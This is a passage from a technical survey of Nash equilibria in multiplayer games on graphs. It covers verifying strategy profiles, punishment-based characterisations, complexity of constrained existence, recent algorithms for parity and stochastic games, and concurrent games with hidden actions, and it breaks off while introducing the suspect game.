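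1. Run all the machines together to find the outcome and each player's present payoff.
2. Choose a player i and build this graph, Gᵢ, from the arena and the other players' machines. Keep every edge at player i's vertices, and elsewhere only the edge that the owner's machine selects.
3. Search Gᵢ, from the starting vertex and the initial memory states, for a path that gives player i more than the present payoff.
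4. If there is one, the profile is not an equilibrium, and following that path is a profitable deviation. Otherwise repeat steps 2 and 3 for the next player. If no player has a better path, the profile is a Nash equilibrium.

The graph with vertices A, B, C and D from the previous section shows how this works when a strategy uses memory. Player 2 owns B and alternates between moving to C and moving to A, while player 1 always moves from A to B but could also move to D. The outcome is D(BCBA)^ω, with an average price of 1.5. Suppose both players want a low average price.

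The play can reach five vertices of G₁: (D, p), (B, p), (C, q), (B, q) and (A, p). Player 1 has a choice only at (A, p). Moving to B completes a cycle of four edges with total price 6, an average of 1.5, and moving to D completes a cycle of five edges with total price 10, an average of 2. Player 1 therefore cannot gain by deviating. Player 1's machine has only one memory state, so G₂ is the original graph without the edge from A to D. In G₂, player 2 can alternate between B and A at an average price of 1. This is a profitable deviation, so the profile is not an equilibrium.

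For mean payoff, only cycles need checking. Any long path in a finite graph breaks up into simple cycles, which repeat no vertex, and leftover edges, which are fewer than the graph's vertices. The leftover edges' effect on the average shrinks to zero as the path grows, so no path has a higher mean payoff than the best reachable simple cycle. According to Bruyère, an algorithm can find the cycle with the highest average weight in polynomial time. A simpler method can check whether the player could do better at all. It subtracts the player's present payoff from every weight and looks for a reachable cycle with a positive total.

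For a parity objective, a player who already wins cannot gain by deviating. For a player who loses, we look for a reachable cycle whose smallest priority is even. One way is to take each even priority k in turn, remove all vertices with priority below k from the reachable part of Gᵢ, and test whether some vertex with priority k still lies on a cycle. The path to the cycle may use the removed vertices, since it visits them only finitely often.

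Suppose instead that player 1 has the parity objective from the previous section, with priorities 2, 3, 1 and 0 at A, B, C and D. Player 1 then loses the current play. But G₁ also has the cycle through D, whose smallest priority is 0, so player 1 can win by moving to D on every visit to A. This move was bad when player 1 was aiming for a low price.

For both kinds of payoff, the best path in Gᵢ is a lasso that repeats no vertex before it returns to its cycle. A deviator therefore never needs more memory than the other machines have jointly, so checking against deviations with unlimited memory requires no extra work.

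### The cost of the check

If every strategy is memoryless, each Gᵢ is no larger than the arena and the whole check is fast. With memory, Gᵢ can grow exponentially with the number of players because the machines' memory sizes multiply, as they do in the search for the outcome. For example, another machine with three memory states adds only three states to the description but can triple the size of the graph.

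Bruyère and Raskin (2025), in *Games with ω-Automatic Preference Relations*, show that checking a profile with one machine per player is PSPACE-complete. This means that an algorithm can do it with polynomial storage, and that it is at least as hard as every other problem solvable with polynomial storage. The algorithm can still take exponential time, but it needs little storage because it never has to write down Gᵢ. It can guess a deviator and then a path, one vertex at a time, keeping only the current position, the start of the cycle, some counters and a record of the priorities on the cycle.

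To prove hardness, Bruyère and Raskin turn a computation on a tape with n cells into a game. Each cell has a player whose machine stores the letter in that cell. When the token reaches a vertex that represents the tape head at cell i, player i's machine applies the program's rule, updates its stored letter and moves the token to the next head position. An additional player chooses at the start between a dead end and letting the computation run, and wins only if the computation accepts its input. In the profile being checked, this player chooses the dead end, so the profile is an equilibrium exactly when the computation does not accept.

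The additional player has only one alternative, and every other player is indifferent between all plays, so only one deviation needs checking. The check is still hard because working out how the other machines would respond to that deviation can take exponentially many steps.

Checking takes much less computation if one machine with a single shared memory describes the whole profile. *Rational Verification and Checking for Nash and Subgame-perfect Equilibria in Graph Games* (Brice, Raskin and van den Bogaard, 2023) gives polynomial-time algorithms for this case, covering parity, mean payoff, discounted sums and the number of steps to a target. This is consistent with the hardness result, because merging separate machines into one can by itself take exponential space.

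Brice and colleagues also allow the machine to leave some moves open, as a protocol might, and check whether every profile it permits is an equilibrium. There is then no single outcome to compare a deviation with, so they track two plays side by side, one that follows the machine throughout and one that follows it until a chosen player deviates. Some permitted profile is not an equilibrium exactly when there is such a pair in which the second play gives that player more. For mean payoff, this again reduces to finding a cycle whose total has the right sign.

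Energy games, in which a player wins if a running total of gains and losses never falls below zero, are the exception. Checking a single profile in these games still takes polynomial time, but checking a machine with open moves is coNP-complete, so it has no polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP.

Payoffs need not be numbers, since the definition of equilibrium only compares one play with another. Bruyère and Raskin describe each player's preferences by an automaton that reads two plays in parallel and accepts if the player prefers the second. Such an automaton can describe a player who first wants to reach a target quickly and, among equally quick plays, prefers those that visit some other vertex infinitely often. It cannot describe mean payoff in general. In *An Automata-Based Approach to Games with ω-Automatic Preferences*, Bruyère, Filiot and colleagues (2026) note that these preferences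 can even be circular, for instance when a player weighs cost against performance and reliability. They prove that deciding whether any equilibrium exists is PSPACE-complete, as is checking a given profile.

### Why one player at a time

The best argument for the unilateral test is that, without an outside authority to enforce an agreement, each component decides for itself whether to do its part. With such an authority, designers could impose any profile they liked, stable or not. In Brice's electricity system, for example, a dam company that can profit by generating power unasked may well do so, even if the protocol forbids it. The test checks whether any player can gain by changing its strategy alone. It fits less well when components can arrange to switch together, because a profile can pass even though two players would both gain by leaving it at the same time.

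Changing one strategy at a time also reduces the computation needed. With n players, the test consists of n separate searches, each with one free strategy, whereas a test that considered every group of players would have to examine 2ⁿ − 1 groups, or 1,023 for ten players. This convenience is not evidence about how components behave. It also helps only with checking, because finding an equilibrium requires choosing strategies that depend on each other. In the seven-vertex game, for example, player 2's best response is to move to v₁ if player 1 plans to move from there to v₃, and to v₂ if player 1 plans to move to v₄.

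Turn-based games offer a further reason, because the players can tell who first departed from the planned play. That play is a single path, and each vertex on it has one owner, so if the token leaves the path, the owner of the vertex where it left must have deviated. Bruyère and Raskin use this to combine separate reactions to each possible deviator into one profile, in which the other players form a coalition to punish whoever deviated.

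This argument depends on every player knowing the plan and seeing the moves, which can fail when players act simultaneously. The players can also identify only one deviator from the first departure. They cannot yet know whether a second player, who acts later, has changed strategy too. A player can also change strategy without changing the play, as player 1 does by switching from profile 7 to profile 5.

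### What an equilibrium leaves open

The seven-vertex game has four equilibria, and both players prefer profiles 1 and 2 to profiles 7 and 8. In profile 7, neither player can get the better outcome by changing strategy alone. If player 2 went to v₁, player 1's strategy would move from there to v₄, and changing player 1's choice at v₁ has no effect as long as player 2 avoids v₁.

An example from Bruyère and Raskin is more extreme. Player 1 chooses at v₀ between v₂ and v₃, and player 2 chooses at v₃ between v₀ and v₁. The token always returns to v₀ from v₁ and v₂. Player 1 wants to reach v₁ as soon as possible, and player 2 wants the play to visit v₂ infinitely often. If player 1 always moves to v₃ and player 2 always moves back to v₀, the play never visits v₁ or v₂, so both fail. The profile is still an equilibrium, because only player 2 can move the token to v₁ and only player 1 can move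 it to v₂. Both succeed in another equilibrium, where player 2 moves from v₃ to v₁ and player 1 always moves from v₀ to v₂ from then on.

The bad equilibrium also disappears if player 1 has even a slight preference for visiting v₂ infinitely often, secondary to reaching v₁, because moving to v₂ then becomes a profitable deviation. Leaving out such a minor preference can therefore lead to the wrong verdict.

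An equilibrium that suits every player may still be bad for the system as a whole. Two dam operators might both earn as much as possible while a town downstream floods, if neither payoff accounts for the flood. The designer has to check separately that the outcome meets system-wide requirements, such as keeping the town from flooding.

The check also doesn't show how players would reach an equilibrium. *Dynamics and Coalitions in Sequential Games* (Brihaye, Geeraerts and colleagues, 2017) studies players who revise their strategies between repeated plays of a game on a finite tree. In lazy improvement, one such process, one player at a time makes a profitable change, changing only choices that the new play passes through. Le Roux and Pauly had already shown that this process always stops if no player's preferences are circular, and that the profiles where it stops are exactly the Nash equilibria.

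The seven-vertex game is a finite tree apart from the loops at its ends, so this result applies. Starting from profile 3, the process can stop at two profiles. If player 1 revises first, the move to v₃ leads to profile 1, where both get 2. If player 2 revises first, the move to v₂ leads to profile 7, where both get 1 and neither wants to change again.

Whether the process stops also depends on the update rule. Brihaye and colleagues prove that it also stops if players may change any choice that improves their payoff from that vertex onwards, even at vertices that the play does not visit. In the seven-vertex game it then always ends in profile 1 or 2. Under several other rules, the process can go on forever. On infinite trees, even lazy improvement may never settle. *A semi-potential for finite and infinite sequential games* (2013) gives an example in which the process keeps coming back arbitrarily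 close to a profile that is not an equilibrium. Failure to settle is less of a problem in synthesis, where a designer can install the strategies directly and only needs the components to have no reason to replace them.

### A game with no best response

Some games have no Nash equilibrium. Bruyère gives an example with one player and two vertices. From v₀ the player can stay or move to v₁, where the token remains forever. The payoff is k if the play visits v₀ exactly k times before moving on, and 0 if it never moves on. Staying forever is not a best response, because leaving immediately gives 1. Leaving after k visits is not a best response either, because staying for one more visit gives k + 1. Every strategy therefore has a profitable deviation. An operator who wants to postpone an overhaul as long as possible, but must not skip it, faces the same problem.

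Even with bounded payoffs, the player may have no best time to leave. For example, if the payoff for leaving after k visits were 1 − 1/k, waiting longer would always be better. Brice and colleagues define an ε-Nash equilibrium as a profile from which no player can gain more than ε by deviating. With payoffs of 1 − 1/k, leaving after at least 1/ε visits is an ε-Nash equilibrium. Bruyère's original game has none for any ε, because the player can always gain more than ε by waiting long enough.

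This problem does not arise for parity or mean-payoff objectives when the other players use finite-state machines. The best payoff in Gᵢ is then the payoff of one of finitely many simple lassos, so a best response exists. This does not by itself guarantee an equilibrium, in which each player's strategy must be a best response to the others.

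## Finding an equilibrium by threatening each possible deviator

Checking a profile takes one search per player. To find an equilibrium on a graph, we can choose the play first and the strategies afterwards, which avoids computing each player's best response to strategies that nobody has chosen yet. The players agree to follow some play ρ. If player i moves the token off ρ, the others drop their own goals and act together to keep player i's payoff as low as they can. They form the punishing coalition, which we treat as a single player −i. If no player can do better by leaving ρ and facing this coalition than by staying on ρ, the agreement is a Nash equilibrium.

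The remaining step is to work out how much a deviator could still get. This is a problem between two players with opposite aims, so it can be solved using the older theory of zero-sum games.

### What a player can secure against everyone else

For a vertex v that player i owns, Bruyère defines

λ(v) = inf over σ₋ᵢ of ( sup over σᵢ of payᵢ(⟨σᵢ, σ₋ᵢ⟩ᵥ) ).

The inner part is the best payoff player i can get against a fixed joint strategy of the coalition. The outer part picks the coalition strategy that minimizes this payoff. So λ(v) is the lowest payoff the coalition can hold player i to from v onwards, and player i has no reason to accept less. For a yes-or-no objective, λ(v) is 1 if player i can force a win from v against everyone else, and 0 otherwise.

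To compute λ, we solve one zero-sum game per player. In the game for player i, we keep the arena and player i's payoff, and merge all the other players into one opponent. The solution gives λ at player i's vertices. For parity objectives and mean payoff, Bruyère cites theorems of Emerson and Jutla (1991) and of Zwick and Paterson (1996), which show that each side has a memoryless strategy that is optimal from every vertex.

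In the seven-vertex game, player 1 owns v₁ and can move from there to v₃ for a payoff of 2, so λ(v₁) = 2. From v₂ both moves give 1, so λ(v₂) = 1. Player 2 owns v₀, and the coalition against player 2 is player 1 alone. If player 2 moves to v₁, player 1 moves to v₄ and player 2 gets 0. Moving to v₂ gives player 2 a payoff of 1 whatever player 1 does, so λ(v₀) = 1. In this calculation player 1 gives up two points by moving to v₄, because a coalition's only aim is to keep the deviator's payoff down.

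### The characterisation theorem

Bruyère attributes the following theorem to Brihaye and colleagues. It has two hypotheses:

- every player's payoff is prefix-independent;
- for each player i and each vertex v of player i, the coalition −i has an optimal strategy, meaning one that holds player i to λ(v) exactly.

Under these hypotheses, a play ρ from v₀ is the outcome of some Nash equilibrium if and only if, at every vertex v on ρ, the owner i of v has payᵢ(ρ) ≥ λ(v).

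*Every equilibrium outcome passes the test.* Let ρ be the outcome of an equilibrium σ, and suppose that some vertex v on ρ has an owner i with payᵢ(ρ) < λ(v). From v on, the other players' strategies in σ form a single coalition strategy. Since λ(v) is an infimum over all coalition strategies, the best that player i can get against this one is at least λ(v), so some reply gives player i more than payᵢ(ρ). Player i can follow ρ to v and then switch to that reply. By prefix-independence, the steps before v do not affect the payoff, so the switch is a profitable deviation, which contradicts σ being an equilibrium.

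*Every play that passes the test is an equilibrium outcome.* Let ρ be such a play, and define the players' strategies as follows. Everyone follows ρ as long as the token is on it. If the token leaves ρ at a vertex v, the owner i of v must have moved it, and from then on the other players use the coalition's optimal strategy from v. Now suppose player i deviates. If the token stays on ρ, the payoff is unchanged. If it leaves at v, player i's payoff from v onwards is at most λ(v), and by prefix-independence the same bound holds for the whole play. Since λ(v) ≤ payᵢ(ρ), player i gains nothing by deviating.

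This half of the proof relies on the players seeing who left the path, which the turn-based model guarantees. It holds whether or not the coalition would want to carry out its threat.

The hypothesis about optimal strategies can fail even with prefix-independent payoffs. Suppose player 1 can either stop with a payoff of 0 or hand the token to player 2, who then moves it between two vertices x and y forever and may stay at either for any number of steps. If player 1 hands over the token, player 1's payoff is the long-run frequency of visits to x (the lower limit), except that a frequency of 0 gives a payoff of 1. Player 2 can push this payoff below any positive number by visiting x rarely, but cannot make it 0. So λ is 0 at player 1's vertex, and stopping passes the test. But stopping is not an equilibrium outcome, because player 1 would get a positive payoff by continuing, whatever strategy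 player 2 has fixed.

### Sorting the plays

The seven-vertex game has four plays. Each passes through v₀ and one of player 1's vertices. The final loops require no further checks because the payoff there equals λ.

| Play | Payoffs | Player 2 at v₀ | Player 1 at v₁ or v₂ | Equilibrium outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v₀v₁v₃^ω | (2, 2) | needs 1, gets 2 | needs 2, gets 2 | Yes |
| v₀v₁v₄^ω | (0, 0) | needs 1, gets 0 | needs 2, gets 0 | No |
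| v₀v₂v₅^ω | (1, 1) | needs 1, gets 1 | needs 1, gets 1 | Yes |
| v₀v₂v₆^ω | (1, 1) | needs 1, gets 1 | needs 1, gets 1 | Yes |

This agrees with the list of eight profiles. The proof also gives the strategies. To support v₀v₂v₅^ω, player 1 must answer a move to v₁ with v₄, which gives profile 7.

When the graph has cycles, two plays with the same payoffs can differ in whether they are equilibrium outcomes. In a mean-payoff game from Bruyère, player 1 owns a vertex x and player 2 owns a vertex y. Moving the token back and forth between x and y gives (0, 3) per step. Player 1 can instead leave x for a loop that gives (1, 1), and player 2 can leave y for a loop that gives (2, 2). The most player 1 can guarantee from x is 1, by leaving, because a hostile player 2 would always send the token back from y. Player 2 can guarantee 2 from y by leaving. Hence λ(x) = 1 and λ(y) = 2.

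Going back and forth forever fails the test because player 1 gets 0 and could get 1 by leaving at x. If the play starts at x and player 1 leaves at once, both players get 1 and the play passes. If the token goes to y and back before player 1 leaves, both still get 1, but the play fails because player 2 could have left at y and got 2. In an equilibrium, each player must get at least as much as they could have got by leaving at any vertex where they had the chance, including vertices that the token visits only once.

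### The folk theorem

Game theorists have long used the same device for repeated games. By the basic folk theorem, if players care about their long-run average payoffs, any achievable combination of averages is the payoff of some Nash equilibrium, provided that each player gets at least the amount to which the others could hold them down. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, that amount is the payoff for mutual defection. Mutual cooperation gives both players more, and the threat of grim trigger supports it.

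λ assigns a number to each vertex because a player's bargaining position changes as the token moves through the graph. In a repeated game, players have the same opportunities in every round, so one number per player is enough.

Both results also have the drawback that such strong threats support many outcomes, including poor ones such as v₀v₂v₅^ω. A designer therefore usually needs an equilibrium that meets further conditions, and first needs to know that any equilibrium exists.

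### Why an equilibrium exists

For parity and mean payoff, we can construct an equilibrium explicitly. Each player i starts with a memoryless strategy that is optimal in the zero-sum game against −i, and we call the resulting play ρ. At any vertex v of player i on ρ, this strategy guarantees player i at least λ(v) from v on, whatever the others do. So ρ passes the test at every vertex, and adding the punishments gives an equilibrium.

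Bruyère reports that equilibria exist far more widely. Chatterjee and colleagues proved this in 2004 for all objectives that finite automata can express, and the result extends to every yes-or-no Borel objective, including energy objectives. Brihaye and colleagues cover quantitative payoffs, among them mean payoff, discounted sums and the cost of reaching a target, and allow players in the same game to have different kinds of payoff.

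### Looking for an equilibrium that meets given bounds

The constrained existence problem asks for an equilibrium whose payoffs respect given bounds, for example that the dam company and the grid operator both win. The theorem turns it into a search for a single play:

1. For each player i, solve the zero-sum game against −i to get λ on player i's vertices.
2. Guess a play, in the form of some finite description.
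3. Check that the payoffs meet the bounds and that each vertex on the play passes the test.

For a parity objective, the description can be a path followed by the set of vertices that the play visits infinitely often. For mean payoff, a lasso is sometimes not enough, so we guess which vertices the play visits and how often it uses each edge in the long run. The frequencies must sum to 1, and at each vertex the inflow must equal the outflow. Each player's average must be at least that player's bound and at least the largest λ among their vertices on the play. These conditions are linear, so we can find suitable frequencies in polynomial time with a linear program.

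The problem is therefore in NP, the class of problems whose positive answers have proofs that can be checked in polynomial time. This holds no matter how slow step 1 is, because the guess can include optimal memoryless strategies for the zero-sum games. Once we fix one side's memoryless strategy, only the other side has choices left, and we can evaluate that strategy in polynomial time.

For parity objectives, a computer can try each set W of players who are supposed to win instead of guessing. It deletes every vertex with λ(v) = 1 whose owner is not in W, because that owner would deviate. It then looks for a reachable part of the remaining graph where the token can keep visiting every vertex forever. If the smallest priority there is odd for some player in W, the computer deletes the vertices with that priority and searches again within what is left of that part. With n players there are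 2ⁿ sets to try, and the work for each set is fast once λ is known.

### What each objective changes

The table gives the test and the complexity of constrained existence for each kind of goal. Bruyère credits the work on yes-or-no objectives to Ummels, Condurache and colleagues, and the work on mean payoff to Ummels and Wojtczak.

| Objective or payoff | When a play can be an equilibrium outcome | Constrained existence |
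|---|---|---|
| Reachability | No losing player owned a vertex on it from which they could have forced a visit to a target | NP-complete |
| Safety | The same for forcing safety, but only up to the loser's first bad vertex | NP-complete |
| Büchi | No losing player owns a vertex on it with λ = 1 | Polynomial time |
| Co-Büchi and parity | As for Büchi | NP-complete |
| Mean payoff | Each player's average is at least the largest λ among their vertices on it | NP-complete |
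| Energy | As for safety, but what a player can force depends on their running total too | Undecidable |
| Discounted sum | At each vertex, the sum still to come is at least λ | At least as hard as the target discounted-sum problem |

Reachability and safety are not prefix-independent, so the theorem does not apply to them directly. With a safety objective, for example, a player has lost for good once the play visits a bad vertex. The fix is to record along the play which players have already won or lost. Adding this record to every vertex of the arena would multiply the arena's size by up to 2ⁿ, but the record changes at most n times along a play, so when guessing a play it is enough to note when those changes happen.

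**Reachability.** A reduction from the satisfiability of logical formulas shows why the problem is hard. One player, who is indifferent between all plays, goes through the variables and chooses "true" or "false" for each. Each clause of the formula has its own player, whose targets are the choices that make the clause true, and the equilibrium must let all of these clause players win. A play in which everybody wins is always an equilibrium, so a suitable equilibrium exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable. The difficulty comes from finding one path on which all the clause players win, since this game involves no threats.

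**Safety, co-Büchi and mean payoff.** An indifferent player tours the clauses forever and picks one literal (a variable or its negation) from each. Every literal also has its own player. Picking x takes the token to a vertex that player x owns and that is bad for player not-x, and picking not-x does the reverse. The owner of such a vertex can let the tour continue or leave for an exit that is safe for all the literal players. One more player loses if the token takes the exit, and the bounds require that player to win. If the tour keeps picking both x and not-x, player x loses but could have won by leaving, so the play is not an equilibrium outcome. A tour that continues forever in equilibrium therefore gives a consistent satisfying assignment, and any satisfying assignment gives such a tour. The same graph works for all three goals, with a weight of −1 in place of a bad vertex for mean payoff.

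**Büchi.** This construction fails for Büchi objectives because visiting additional vertices can never spoil them. In any part of the graph where the token can circulate, visiting every vertex infinitely often is best for all players. This also determines who wins there, so we don't need to try all the sets W. If a losing player owns a vertex with λ = 1, no equilibrium play that ends in this part can use that vertex, so we delete it and split what remains into smaller parts. Smaller parts have no new winners, so a deletion never has to be undone, and the procedure ends after polynomially many steps. Co-Büchi objectives lack this property because a smaller part can contain fewer bad vertices and so have more winners.

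An energy player wins if their running total never drops below zero, and this total can serve as a counter. No algorithm can decide whether a program halts if it has two counters and can add 1, subtract 1 and branch on whether a counter is zero. An indifferent player runs such a program by moving the token. Each counter has two players, K and T, whose totals both equal the counter during the run. The bounds require K to win and T to lose.

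Since K wins, the run never subtracts from an empty counter. T's total matches K's until the program halts, when a final loop keeps lowering it, so T can lose only if the program halts. Whenever the run treats the counter as zero, the token passes through a vertex where T may leave, which lowers T's total by 1 and never lowers it again. If the counter were positive, T would win by leaving. Every test for zero is therefore correct in equilibrium, and an equilibrium within the bounds exists exactly when the program halts. Energy games always have an equilibrium, but no algorithm can decide in general whether they have one within the bounds.

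**Discounted sum.** Suppose an indifferent player chooses weight a or b at every step, player 1 receives the discounted sum of the weights, and player 2 receives its negative. Requiring at least t for player 1 and at least −t for player 2 forces the sum to be exactly t. Deciding whether this is possible is the target discounted-sum problem, the question about exact totals from the first section. According to Bruyère's survey, discounted sum was the only classical payoff for which constrained existence of Nash equilibria had not been solved.

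### How much memory the threats need

Each player in such an agreement has to remember whether someone has left the path and, if so, who. If the outcome is a lasso and the punishments are memoryless, a machine with about one state per step of the lasso and one per possible deviator is enough. Each step state specifies the vertex that the machine should read. If it reads a different one, the owner of the previous vertex has deviated, and the machine switches permanently to the state for punishing that player.

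In the equilibrium built from optimal strategies, the lasso repeats no vertex before it closes, so each machine needs at most about |V| + n states. Brihaye and colleagues prove a linear bound of this kind for a wide class of games. Each player has a memoryless main strategy and, for each other player, a memoryless punishing strategy. Earlier constructions for the cost of reaching a target needed exponential memory.

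Some equilibrium outcomes require strategies with memory. In the graph with vertices A, B, C and D from earlier sections, player 1 wants to reach C at low cost and player 2 wants a low average price. The play A(BC)^ω gives player 1 a cost of only 2 and player 2 an average price of 2. If player 1 always moves from A to B, player 2 can lower the average to 1 by alternating between A and B. If player 1 always moves from A to D, the play takes a detour that player 1 would rather avoid. Player 1 therefore has to move to B the first time and to D if the token returns to A. Every cycle available to player 2 then has an average price of 2, so A(BC)^ω is an equilibrium outcome.

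Finite memory is not always enough when there are bounds to meet. Suppose a third player, who is indifferent between all outcomes, owns two vertices. Each step spent staying at the first gives players 1 and 2 the payoffs (2, 0), each step spent staying at the second gives (0, 2), and moving between them gives (0, 0). Every play is an equilibrium outcome, because players 1 and 2 own no vertices and the third player is indifferent. If players 1 and 2 must both average at least 1, the token has to keep visiting both vertices. Any lasso that does this spends a fixed positive share of its steps on moving, so the two averages add up to less than 2. If the stays instead have lengths 1, 2, 3 and so on, this share tends to 0 and both players average exactly 1, but this again requires counting without limit.

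Le Roux and Pauly proved that, under some general conditions, a multiplayer game has a Nash equilibrium in finite-memory strategies if such strategies suffice to win certain two-player games. There is one of these games for each player and each threshold, in which the player tries to get more than the threshold and the others try to prevent it. The proof is constructive and gives bounds on the memory. The theorem generalises the result of Brihaye and colleagues. It does not conflict with the example of the growing stays, because it guarantees only that at least one finite-memory equilibrium exists.

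All these machines grow with the arena, since they store the lasso step by step. Main avoids this growth for reachability and for reaching a target at least cost. From any equilibrium, Main constructs another in which the same players reach their targets at no greater cost, with a memory that depends only on the number of players. The new outcome consists of a few segments, roughly one for each target the play must reach, and takes a direct route through each. The machines remember the current segment and who moved last. If a player strays to another vertex of the same segment, the others carry on from there, and they punish only when the token leaves the segment. The construction also works on infinite arenas. For Büchi objectives, Main also obtains finite-memory equilibria with the same winners, but without a memory bound independent of the arena.

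### How fast one can solve the zero-sum games

Everything above takes λ as given, but for decades nobody knew how quickly one could compute it. Emerson and Jutla asked in 1991 whether parity games have a polynomial-time algorithm. The problem is in both NP and co-NP, so there is a short proof of who wins, whichever player it is. This suggested that the problem was not among the hardest in NP. The first algorithms took exponential time, and subexponential ones followed in the 2000s. In 2017 Calude and colleagues found a quasi-polynomial algorithm. Its running time is the number of vertices raised to an exponent that grows only logarithmically with the number of priorities. Several other such algorithms soon followed.

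*Attractors Is All You Need* (van der Heijden, November 2025) claims to solve parity games in polynomial time, taking O(n² · (n + m)) time for a game with n vertices and m edges. The algorithm uses attractors, which are the sets of vertices from which a player can force the token into a given target. It repeatedly computes a region that one player supposedly wins, removes it and continues with the rest.

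The algorithm is incorrect as the paper defines it, as a game with four vertices shows. The players are Even and Odd, and Even wins if the smallest recurring priority is even.

- a has priority 1 and leads to b.
- b has priority 2 and belongs to Odd, who can move to c or d.
- c has priority 2 and leads back to b.
- d has priority 0 and leads to a.

Even wins from every vertex. If Odd moves to d infinitely often, priority 0 recurs. Otherwise the token eventually moves only between b and c, where the only priority is 2.

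The algorithm first looks for a region that Odd wins. It starts with the only vertex of odd priority, a, and adds all vertices from which Odd can force the token to a, here all four. It would then discard a if Even could force the token from a to a vertex of smaller even priority, here d. Even cannot, because Odd can keep the token moving between b and c. The algorithm therefore keeps a and assigns the whole graph to Odd. This is wrong because Odd can avoid d only by never returning to a. The example contradicts the paper's theorem that the computed region always belongs to the player in question, and the claimed running time depends on that theorem.

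The question was settled a year later through a larger class of games. In a stochastic game with perfect information, two opponents take turns as before, but some moves have random results. Simple stochastic games belong to this class, and mean-payoff games are the case without chance. Parity games reduce to mean-payoff games. If there are n vertices and the largest priority is D, each edge leaving a vertex of priority p gets the weight n^(D−p), with a minus sign if p is odd. On a cycle that repeats no vertex, the smallest priority then outweighs all the others together, so the sign of the average weight shows who wins. The weights can be very large, but they have only polynomially many digits. Bodirsky, Loho and Skomra, in *Reducing Stochastic Games to Semidefinite Programming*, translate all three kinds of game into a well-studied type of optimisation problem.

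The time bounds for the larger class fell quickly in 2026. In *Improved subexponential analysis of the Random-Action-Removal algorithm*, Zwick (2026) analysed what was then the fastest known randomised algorithm. The algorithm takes one player's strategy, removes a random move that the strategy does not use, and solves the smaller game recursively. If the removed move would improve the resulting strategy, the algorithm switches to that move and starts again from the improved strategy. With n states and m moves for that player, the expected time is e^O(√(n ln(m/n))). Zwick still called the existence of a polynomial-time algorithm a major open problem.

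In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, which *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) describes. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of part of this release, lists quasi-polynomial algorithms for mean-payoff, stochastic and parity games. Such algorithms had existed for parity games since 2017, but they were a large step for the other two. At the end of November, *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) listed a polynomial-time algorithm for finding optimal strategies in zero-sum stochastic games with perfect information. Because of the reductions, parity, mean-payoff and simple stochastic games can then also be solved in polynomial time.

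A related result from the same week would not have been enough. Huiberts reports in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that OpenAI found a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, in which the number of arithmetic operations does not depend on the size of the numbers. One can turn parity and payoff games into linear programs, but the known translation produces coefficients with exponentially many digits, so each of the polynomially many operations can take exponential time.

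For multiplayer games with parity or mean payoff objectives, the polynomial-time algorithm lets us compute λ, and with it some Nash equilibrium, in polynomial time. If the number of players is fixed, constrained existence can also be decided in polynomial time. For parity, there are only constantly many sets W to try. For mean payoff, we can try each combination of the players' largest requirements, delete the vertices with higher requirements, and solve a linear program for each remaining part of the graph. There are at most about |V|ⁿ such combinations. Constrained existence remains NP-complete when the number of players is not fixed. In the games built from logical formulas, λ is easy to determine, and the hard part is choosing which players to satisfy.

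## Simultaneous moves and hidden actions: who deviated?

The threats in the previous section must target the component that deviated, which is always clear in a turn-based game. When components act simultaneously, several of them may have been able to cause the same departure from the expected play.

Suppose three devices share a radio channel. In each time slot, every device either transmits or waits, and transmissions in the same slot collide and are lost. Under their agreement, device 1 transmits in a given slot while devices 2 and 3 wait. If there is a collision, device 2 or device 3 broke the agreement, but device 1 cannot tell which.

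### Games without a pure equilibrium

A concurrent game gives each player a set of available actions at each vertex v, and a transition function δ maps v and the joint action a = (a₁, …, aₙ) to the next vertex δ(v, a). In *Pure Nash Equilibria in Concurrent Deterministic Games*, Bouyer, Brenguier and colleagues (2015) motivate such games with timed systems, where each player picks a delay and an action, and the player with the shortest delay makes the move. A turn-based arena cannot express this, because nobody knows in advance whose delay will be shortest.

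Turn-based games with parity objectives always have a Nash equilibrium, but concurrent games may not. In matching pennies, the standard example, two players each choose heads or tails. Player 1 wins if the choices match, and player 2 wins if they differ. Whatever they choose, the loser could have won by switching, so none of the four pure profiles is an equilibrium. An equilibrium does exist if the players may choose at random. Neither player has a winning strategy, so the game is also not determined.

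Bouyer and colleagues also use matching pennies as a building block. To find out whether a game G has an equilibrium in which player 1 wins, we can put a round of matching pennies before G. One result of the round leads into G and the other leads to a sink, where player 1 wins and player 2 does worse than in any play of G. If the planned actions led to the sink, player 2 would switch and enter G. If they led to a play of G that player 1 loses, player 1 would switch and go to the sink. The new game therefore has an equilibrium exactly if G has one in which player 1 wins. So in concurrent games, asking whether any equilibrium exists can be as hard as asking for one with a prescribed winner.

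### Punishing without knowing who deviated

Players who can see each other's actions can find the deviator by comparing those actions with the plan. Bouyer and colleagues assume instead that players see only the vertices, since in a distributed system often only the effects of an action are visible. Players also know their own past actions, but this gives them no extra information, because a player who has followed a pure strategy can work those actions out from the vertices.

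A game with players A, B and C shows the difference. At v, A and B each choose *keep* or *switch*, and C has no choice.

- If both keep or both switch, the token goes to t and stays there, and A and B both lose.
- If exactly one of them switches, the token goes to s. There C moves it to w_A, where only A wins, or to w_B, where only B wins.

C gets the same payoff everywhere. The plan is for A and B both to keep.

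With visible actions, C can answer a switch by A with w_B and a switch by B with w_A. Neither A nor B can then gain by switching, so the plan is an equilibrium. With hidden actions, the history is vs in both cases, so C must give the same answer to both. A gains by switching if that answer is w_A, and B gains if it is w_B, so no strategy of C makes the plan an equilibrium.

The game still has other equilibria. In one, A switches, B keeps and C moves to w_A. B loses, but if B also switched, the token would only go to t.

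The plan would also become stable if C could move from s to t, because that move punishes both A and B. Players can therefore enforce an agreement without identifying the deviator, as long as one response is bad enough for everyone who might have deviated.

### The suspect game

Bouyer and colleagues turn this idea into a zero-sum, turn-based game, which they call the suspect game. Bhaduri (2025), in *The Complexity of Pure Strategy Relevant Equilibria in Concurrent Games*, gives a compact account of it. Suppose that the plan at v is the joint action a and that the token then moves to v′. The suspects are the players who could have caused this move alone:

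Susp(v, v′, a) = { i : δ(v, (a′ᵢ, a₋ᵢ)) = v′ for some action a′ᵢ available to i at v }.

If v′ is the planned vertex δ(v, a), every player is a suspect, because each can produce the move by playing their planned action. In the three-player game, if the plan is for A and B to keep, a move from v to s makes both of them suspects, but not C.

The two opponents in the suspect game are Eve, who tries to show that a given play π is an equilibrium outcome, and Adam, who tries to find a profitable deviation. A position (v, P) consists of the current vertex and the set of players who are still suspects. At the start P contains everyone. Each round has three steps:

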